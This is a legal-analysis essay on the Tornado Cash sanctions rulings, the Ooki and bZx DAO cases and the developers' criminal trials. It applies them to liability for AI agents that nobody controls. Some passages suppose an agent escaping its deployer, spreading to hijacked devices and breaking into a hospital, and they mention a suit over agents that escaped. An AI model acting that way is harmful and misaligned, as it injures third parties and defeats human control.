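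The pools are not services either. Willett treated a service as human effort, such as a lawyer's advice, and no human makes any effort when a pool pays out. He called the pool a tool, which does nothing until a user makes a deposit or enters a key.

He treated changeable contracts differently because someone controls them. A developer who can disconnect a contract can exclude everyone from it, and a customer who uses it may be making a deal with that developer. To block a changeable contract, OFAC must still find a foreigner with an interest in it. The court left open whether Tornado Cash is an entity and whether it had an interest in the pools.

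Law firms' summaries, such as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* and Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), treat *Loper Bright* as a major reason for the result. Willett wrote that the Treasury would lose even under OFAC's definition, but he could say so only because he was interpreting that definition himself. A judge who still deferred to OFAC on the meaning of "contracts of any nature whatsoever" could easily have upheld the listing, as Pitman did.

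### How the sanctions ended

The Treasury did not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. It took Tornado Cash off the list on March 21, 2025, a course that Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) contrasts with an appeal. The official notice from OFAC (2025) unblocked Tornado Cash and all its addresses but kept the sanctions on Roman Semenov, one of the founders. (Prosecutors had separately charged him and a co-founder, Roman Storm.)

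The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told Pitman in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The plaintiffs objected that OFAC could put Tornado Cash back on the list at any time, and Pitman agreed. In his final judgment, which Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* quotes, he noted that the government had not promised to keep Tornado Cash off the list. He declared the designation unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reported the decision on April 28.

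Coin Center, a cryptocurrency research and advocacy group, had brought a parallel case in Florida. On October 30, 2023, a district judge ruled for the Treasury on much the same grounds as Pitman, and Coin Center appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. That court never ruled on the merits, so no split between appeals courts arose, although CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* describes the case as setting one up. After the delisting, both sides asked the Eleventh Circuit to end the case and vacate the Florida ruling. It did so in July 2025, according to The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* (2025). No ruling from either lawsuit now contradicts Willett's opinion, but that opinion binds federal judges only in the Fifth Circuit's three states.

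The Treasury can still sanction crypto services that people run. Greenbacker and colleagues noted in March 2025 that the rulings did not affect the listings of two other mixers, Blender.io and Sinbad.io. In September 2026 OFAC sanctioned BitBank, a crypto exchange controlled by an already-sanctioned Iranian financier, according to the Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Digital Asset Exchange Enabling the Iranian Regime*. The BitBank sanctions don't test the ruling on the pools, because a known person controls the exchange.

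The House passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a large crypto bill, by 294 votes to 134 in 2025. On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking it up, as EconoTimes reported in November. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) calls the vote a major setback for the industry. The bill is mainly about which agencies regulate crypto markets, so passing it might not have settled what counts as property under IEEPA.

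### Objections to the ruling

The *Van Loon* ruling seems to reward developers for giving up the power to stop their smart contracts, since OFAC may be able to block a contract only if its developer keeps that power. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) calls the difference between the two kinds of contract a critical technical distinction. Laws on DAOs, however, can push developers to keep control. Wyoming, for example, requires the smart contracts of a DAO LLC to be upgradeable, so a developer who complies gives up the protection of *Van Loon*.

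There are two decent replies. First, developers also make code immutable for honest reasons, mainly so that no one, including themselves, can steal the deposits. Second, the ruling doesn't protect the people behind the code. OFAC kept Semenov on its sanctions list after it had to remove the pools.

A second difficulty is that something without an owner may still be capable of being owned. The fox in *Pierson v. Post* had no owner until someone caught it. This example doesn't defeat Willett's test, because nobody can ever take control of a pool, but the test then depends heavily on that impossibility being permanent. In 2016, after a hacker drained an investment fund called The DAO, most of the Ethereum community agreed to rewrite the ledger and return the money. Arbitrum's Security Council has likewise moved stolen ether without the thieves' key. So an immutable contract is one that nobody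 can change unless the people who run the network decide to, and a court might one day have to decide whether a contract is beyond anyone's control if a twelve-member council can override it.

Willett's weakest point is probably his claim that the developers withdrew their offer. If I post a reward and then lose the ability to take the poster down, it's not clear that I've withdrawn the reward. The law also recognizes offers that nobody can revoke. But the ownership test would decide the case without this argument.

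The two judges disagreed most deeply about whether to treat the pools as part of a mixing business. Pitman saw an organization that ran one, in which the pools attract customers and the relayers' fees bring in money. Willett considered only the pools. A business can depend on something it doesn't own, which favors Willett, but here the founders of the business also built the pools. I don't think the word "property" can settle this. It depends on whether a court may treat several pieces of software as one thing when the same people built them to work together, and that question will come up again with AI agents.

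Willett also pointed out that the sanctions had not blocked the North Koreans. But sanctions work by deterring other people, and a mixer needs many users to hide where money came from. If law-abiding Americans leave the pool, the hackers who remain are easier to trace. This is a good argument for having the power to ban a mixer, but a much weaker argument that Congress granted that power in 1977 by using the word "property".

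The property-law blog inversecondemnation accepts the court's conclusion but doubts that lawyers' usual picture of property as a bundle of separate rights suits this kind of code, calling the fit "a square-peg-in-a-round-hole situation".

### The parts of an AI agent

The court held that the pools' code was not property, but that holding did not extend to the ether passing through them. Applying the ruling to an AI agent therefore means asking, for each part of the agent, whether anyone could keep other people from using it. The last column of the table gives one interpretation of how Willett's reasoning would apply to AI, a question the court did not have to decide in *Van Loon*.

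| Part of the agent | Who could exclude others | Would the reasoning shield it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto at an ordinary address | Whoever has the private key and, for a stablecoin, the issuer | Probably not |
| Rented server | The hosting company | No |
| Model weights that the maker keeps secret | The maker | No |
| Open model weights | Nobody, once people have downloaded them, but each computer's owner can delete the copy on it | Perhaps the published weights, but not a copy on a particular machine |
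| Changeable smart contract | Whoever can change it | No |
| Immutable smart contract | Nobody | Yes, though probably not the money in it |

The ether in an agent's wallet can still be property even if only the agent has the private key, as in the founder's example, and no human can move it. A lawyer could argue otherwise by quoting Willett's remark that nobody can control the ether in the pools, but Willett asked whether a thing is *capable* of being owned. The agent could send its ether to anyone tomorrow, and that person would own it. Similarly, gold in a safe is still property after everyone has forgotten the combination. In the founder's case, the dissolved company is even the owner on paper.

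An agent could put its ether into an immutable contract that does nothing except pay the host $1,000 a month. Nobody could stop the payments, but the government could still forbid the host to accept them if a statute covered the case.

An agent's server is like a vending machine in that somebody can unplug it. Thousands of computers keep a copy of a Tornado Cash pool, so removing it from one of them changes nothing. An agent normally runs on one machine or a few, and each belongs to someone. Even an agent that had spread to a thousand hijacked TV boxes would be running on private property. It might be very hard to stop, but Willett's test requires that nobody be able to control it, and most ownerless agents could be controlled even though nobody is currently doing so.

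Willett accepted that patents and copyrights are property, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights (its parameters). The company that publishes an open model usually attaches a license, which suggests that it thinks it owns something. But it cannot recall the downloaded copies, just as the developers of Tornado Cash cannot recall the pools. Whether the weights are property could matter if the Treasury tried to ban Americans from running a foreign company's open model. The company could also argue that published weights are "informational materials," like books and films, and that IEEPA does not let the president restrict trade in them.

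The ruling fully protects **immutable contracts**. Marino and Juels imagine an agent launching a pyramid scheme as an immutable contract. OFAC could not block that contract's code in the Fifth Circuit, even if a foreign government had started the agent.

IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest is a bigger obstacle to sanctioning ownerless agents than the meaning of property. The trading agent has an American company behind it and no foreign involvement, so OFAC could not use the act against it even if every part of it were property. If North Korean hackers had launched the agent and still controlled it, OFAC could block the wallet as theirs. If they had truly given up control, the government would have to argue that they kept some interest, perhaps an expectation of profit. Pitman's broad reading of "interest" would support that argument, and Willett's opinion leaves the point open.

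OFAC probably could not list the agent in its own name either. Pitman's ruling was the more favorable of the two to the Treasury, but even he called Tornado Cash an association only because it had a group of people behind it, and the agent has none. Bayern's company without members would be easier to sanction, as long as it was foreign, because a company is an entity even if it has no members.

The hospital can sue for the agent's money under ordinary law without OFAC's help, and nothing in *Van Loon* prevents a court from ordering a freeze or forfeiture of crypto. But if the agent sent its $1 million in ether through one of the pools, the hospital might never find out which address the money went to, and there would be nobody at the pool to receive a court order.

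### What would settle the matter

Congress could change the result with one sentence, by defining property in IEEPA to include software whether or not anyone can own it. Willett practically invited this when he wrote that Congress might update the act. It would be cleaner to let the Treasury forbid Americans to use a named piece of software, regardless of whether it counts as property. Such an order would apply to people, who can obey it, rather than to a pool. The Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, took a similar approach in October 2023, when it proposed that banks and exchanges report transactions involving mixers, a rule that would work even if nobody owned the mixer.

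A ban on using software would face a challenge under the First Amendment, because American courts have treated source code as speech. Judge Pitman rejected such a challenge in 2023, partly because people could still publish and study the code. The plaintiffs dropped the argument on appeal, so the Fifth Circuit did not address it.

Neither change would apply to the founder's agent as long as the statute covered only foreign threats. For a domestic agent, Congress would have to let a judge declare that nobody controls it and order hosts, exchanges and stablecoin issuers to refuse to serve it. The judge would first have to hold a hearing at which an owner could come forward.

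The courts could also settle part of this. If OFAC listed another immutable contract and an appeals court in another circuit upheld the listing, the Supreme Court would have a reason to take the case. For AI agents, though, a case about money would be more useful than another case about code. Sooner or later a government or a victim will ask a court to freeze or forfeit ether whose key only an agent has. If the judge holds that the ether is property even though no person can move it, *Van Loon* will protect very little that an agent needs. If the judge extends Willett's test to the money, anyone will be able to put an agent's funds beyond the reach of the law just by making sure that no human keeps the key.

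## Whom courts have found behind self-running code

A court may hold people responsible for a piece of code even if nobody can own it. In the cases so far, the people who launched supposedly self-running software had usually kept some connection to it, such as a vote, a key, a website or an income. If most "ownerless" agents have someone like that behind them, the hospital's predicament will be rare.

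### The lawsuit delivered to a chat box

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a crypto trading service through a Delaware company called bZeroX. Customers put up collateral to bet with borrowed money on whether one cryptocurrency would rise against another. Smart contracts handled the trades, but the founders had "administrator keys" that let them rewrite the code, pause trading and redirect customers' money. They used the keys several times after thefts. They never registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, and their website advertised that customers didn't have to prove who they were.

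In August 2021 Bean and Kistner handed the keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders would vote on how to use them. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* quotes Kistner explaining on a public call that the aim was to make the service "future-proof", so that when regulators demanded compliance there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The service otherwise ran much as before, offering the same trades and charging fees, and Bean and Kistner kept promoting it and voting their own tokens.

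In September 2022 the two founders and their company settled with the CFTC for $250,000, without admitting or denying its findings, and the founders agreed to leave the DAO. The CFTC sued Ooki DAO the same day. The DAO had no address and no officers, so the agency sent the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in the DAO's online forum. The chat box gave automated replies, according to Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules*.

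Nobody appeared for the DAO, but four crypto investors and advocacy groups filed briefs objecting. They argued that a DAO is a technology, and that suing one is like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), writing that the service was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible". He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, so it could sue the group that now had them. He found that the token holders were an unincorporated association, a group that acts together under a common name without formally registering, and that their common purpose was to govern the DAO.

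Orrick accepted service through the chat box and forum because the DAO had set itself up so that outsiders could reach it only online. The notice had also reached members, who discussed the lawsuit in the forum and voted on how to respond. As a precaution, he had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner too, since they still held tokens.

This is of limited help to the hospital because the trading agent has no members who would see a message sent to it, though the agent itself might well reply, perhaps more intelligently than Ooki's chat box did.

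The DAO never defended itself, and Orrick ruled against it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and permanently barred the DAO from committing them again. He also ordered its website removed, which he thought might be the only way to give the ban any effect. According to the CFTC (2023), this part of the order also covers companies that host the site or register its domain name. As Ifrah Law points out, the order did not require anyone to shut down the smart contracts themselves. Customers who knew how to use them without the website could presumably continue to do so.

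In a default judgment the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. *Ooki* is therefore good authority that a plaintiff can sue a DAO, but weaker evidence of what would happen to a DAO that defended itself. Orrick also left open whether individual token holders would have to pay, though he doubted that the CFTC could collect from them the money it sought from the DAO's treasury.

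### When a token makes someone a partner

Two people who run a business together for profit are normally partners, even if they signed nothing and never thought of themselves that way. Each partner in a general partnership is liable for all of its debts. If a DAO is a general partnership, a victim can seek the full amount owed from its richest member, not only from its treasury.

Customers of the same trading service tried this after a theft in November 2021, when the DAO was still called bZx DAO. A hacker emailed one of its developers a Word document containing malware. This gave the hacker access to the developer's personal wallet, and through it to private keys controlling customers' money on two of the three blockchains the service used. Customers lost about $55 million. The DAO voted to compensate them partly with "debt tokens" that it would buy back gradually, which the customers said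 would take thousands of years.

Nineteen customers, who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each, sued the DAO, its founders and two investors for negligence. In *Sarcuni et al v. bZx DAO et al* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the US District Court for the Southern District of California let the claims against Kistner and the investors go ahead. He dismissed the claims against Bean and two of the founders' companies but allowed the customers to amend their complaint. The law firm Proskauer summarizes the ruling as holding that, on the facts in the complaint, people who allegedly held the DAO's governance tokens could be members of a general partnership. Another firm, Dechert, warns in *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* that, if other courts agree, simply owning a token could make someone liable.

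Burns also had to decide whether the DAO owed its customers a duty of care. California usually doesn't let people recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness unless they had a special relationship with the defendant. He found one, partly because the service existed for these customers and had promised them their money was safe. The hospital had no dealings with the trading agent, so it would do better to base its claim on physical harm or damage to its equipment, and its lawyers might have to argue about whether wrecked software counts.

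*Samuels v. Lido DAO* applied partnership law to large investment firms. Lido pools people's ether and earns rewards by using it to help run the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money, and argued that Lido should have registered them as securities. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco held that Samuels had plausibly described a general partnership whose partners included Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. He dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege that it had taken part in Lido's governance or talked about doing so, according to Winston & Strawn (2024).

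*Sarcuni* and *Lido* were rulings on motions to dismiss, where a judge asks only whether the complaint, if true, states a plausible claim. Neither judge found that any investor owed money.

The judges and the CFTC also defined membership differently. The CFTC counted people who had voted their tokens. Orrick thought that token holders who never voted were probably members too, because the reason to hold a token was to be able to vote. Chhabria wanted some sign of participation. The definition greatly affects the number of potential defendants. Blockworks found about 1,200 addresses holding Ooki's token but only 103 listed members of the DAO, although one person can have many addresses.

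The Law Commission reports that DAOs increasingly use limited companies and other existing legal forms, partly in response to the American litigation.

### Tornado Cash's developers on trial

In 2020, the developers of Tornado Cash gave up the power to change its pools. This later helped defeat the US sanctions on the pools in *Van Loon*, but two of the developers were still convicted.

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He argued that the software ran by itself and he could not control what people did with it. The judges answered that it worked exactly as he and his colleagues had designed it, with no serious barrier to criminals. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody with an electronic tag to prepare his case.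 A Dutch appeal court can reconsider the facts as well as the law, so the conviction carries less weight than a final ruling would.

Roman Storm went on trial in Manhattan in July 2025. The jury reached a verdict on only one of three counts.

1. **Conspiracy to launder money.** The jury could not agree.
2. **Conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.** The jury found Storm guilty. The maximum sentence is five years.
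3. **Conspiracy to violate sanctions on North Korea.** The jury could not agree.

The name of the second count is misleading because prosecutors dropped the argument that Storm should have registered the business before the trial began. They argued instead that the business moved money he knew to be criminal. Judge Katherine Polk Failla had already ruled that a business can transmit money without ever controlling it, which removed what might have been Storm's best defense. Prosecutors also stressed what the founders had kept after 2020, including the website most customers used and TORN tokens worth millions of dollars.

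Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors asked her for a retrial on the two deadlocked counts.

Meanwhile, the Justice Department had become more lenient towards developers. In April 2025 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to stop targeting mixers and similar services for what their users do. Two weeks after the Storm verdict, another senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said the department would not approve new charges like Storm's second count where software is truly decentralized and the developer has no custody of users' assets. A later administration could reverse this policy. The House version of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would give such developers firmer protection by specifying that they are not money transmitters, but the bill has stalled in the Senate.

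None of this protects a developer who hides behind a false name and runs the service personally. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixer, and found the forensic evidence linking him to it sufficiently reliable. That mixer plainly had an operator, and the dispute was over who it was. An anonymous deployer who still collects an agent's profits could face the same kind of investigation.

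### Five signs of control

Courts and prosecutors in these cases relied mainly on five facts, though they treated none of them as a fixed test. The cases also did not involve AI agents, so the table is only one interpretation of how each fact would apply to an agent's deployer.

| Sign of control | Deployer has died | Deployer has renounced control | Deployer has lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that carry a vote | Heirs may inherit them, and other holders may still be alive | Evidence against a deployer who kept some | Evidence of control if a vote could still stop the agent |
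| Keys that can change the code | Useful only if someone finds them | No help to a victim if the deployer really destroyed every copy | The deployer may have been careless in losing them |
| A website that brings in customers | Someone else may be running it | Evidence against a deployer who still runs it | The deployer can usually take it down |
| Fees from users | Any that reach the estate are a clue for investigators | Evidence that the deployer is still in business | Evidence against a deployer who keeps taking them |
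| Profit from the agent's success | Heirs may profit without knowing why | Suggests that the renunciation was partly for show | Weak evidence alone, stronger if the deployer does nothing to stop the agent |

Most of the signs disappear when the deployer dies. The founder in the running example had no partners, and her agent has no tokens, public website or customers. Even if the hospital searched as hard as the CFTC did, it might find only her dissolved company.

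The result would be different if she had launched the agent with four friends through an unregistered DAO, with equal votes and a plan to share the profits. Her death would leave four people who could vote to stop the agent. If a court held this partnership liable for the attack and the hospital recovered $2 million from the stablecoin's issuer, the hospital could pursue any one of the friends for the remaining $8 million. If the founder's estate was empty, a friend who paid the full $8 million could ask each of the other three for $2 million.

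A deployer who has renounced control may still be liable because of what they kept. Pertsev and Storm were convicted even though they had given up the power to change Tornado Cash's code. An agent's developer who seals the private key inside a trusted execution environment, but still runs the agent's website and holds a tenth of its tokens, is in a similar position. But the convictions depended on both men knowing that criminals were using Tornado Cash, and someone who launches an agent to trade crypto may have no idea that it will break into a hospital.

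A deployer that loses control of an agent by accident hasn't transferred that control to anyone, so these cases add little to ordinary negligence law. California's suit against OpenAI concerns how the company let its agents escape, and the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI still controlled them.

### Passive holders and neutral tools

The CFTC was divided over *Ooki*. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, Mersinger (2022) agreed that the founders should answer for what they had done but objected to penalizing people for voting. She gave the example of two token holders, one of whom votes once, on something unrelated to trading law, and becomes personally liable for every violation by the DAO, while the other doesn't vote and isn't liable. Even a vote to obey the law would make someone a member. She concluded that the CFTC's approach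 would discourage people from voting.

A rule that makes voting risky is a serious problem for AI agents. If a DAO's agent starts behaving dangerously, the DAO's token holders may be the only people who can switch it off, and the rule discourages them from voting to do so. Orrick's broader definition avoids this problem because it also counts people who abstain as members, but it could make someone who bought $50 worth of tokens and forgot about them liable for millions.

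Programmers of general-purpose software, such as the ElizaOS toolkit, cannot supervise everyone who builds an agent with it, and developers of open-weight models have the same complaint.

The reply is that a rule requiring present control would be very easy to avoid. If handing over the keys had ended everyone's responsibility, every unregistered trading service would have had a reason to do it. Kistner described the plan in public. Ian McGinley, then the CFTC's enforcement director, said the founders had created the DAO "with an evasive purpose" and called the judgment a wake-up call.

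Mersinger would have held Bean and Kistner liable for aiding and abetting, because they knew what the DAO was doing and intentionally helped it. This is a better basis for government penalties than membership alone, because it covers people who renounce control to keep an illegal business going but not a token holder who only voted on a new logo. It would not cover a deployer who was merely careless, which is probably the more common case with AI agents. In those cases, a court should ask whether it was reasonable to launch an agent that nobody could stop. The court would then judge the decision to renounce control as part of the deployer's conduct, so the deployer could not use it as an excuse.

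### A defendant who kept nothing

These cases are a biased sample of self-running software. Regulators and victims sue when they can find someone to sue. Bean and Kistner, for example, had promoted their service in interviews and on YouTube. A case in which investigators found nobody would probably never have led to a published ruling. So the rulings show that claims of autonomy are often exaggerated, but not how often there is truly no person to reach.

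The founder's case would not settle much either, since it would probably end in another default judgment.

A better test would involve a living developer who launches an agent for an honest purpose, seals its key in hardware that nobody can open, and keeps no tokens, website or income. Two years later the agent injures a stranger. In court, the developer admits to building the agent but argues that nobody has controlled it since. Orrick could say that someone must be responsible because a group of people had the keys. With no keyholders in this case, the judge would have to decide whether giving up control of the agent was itself wrongful.
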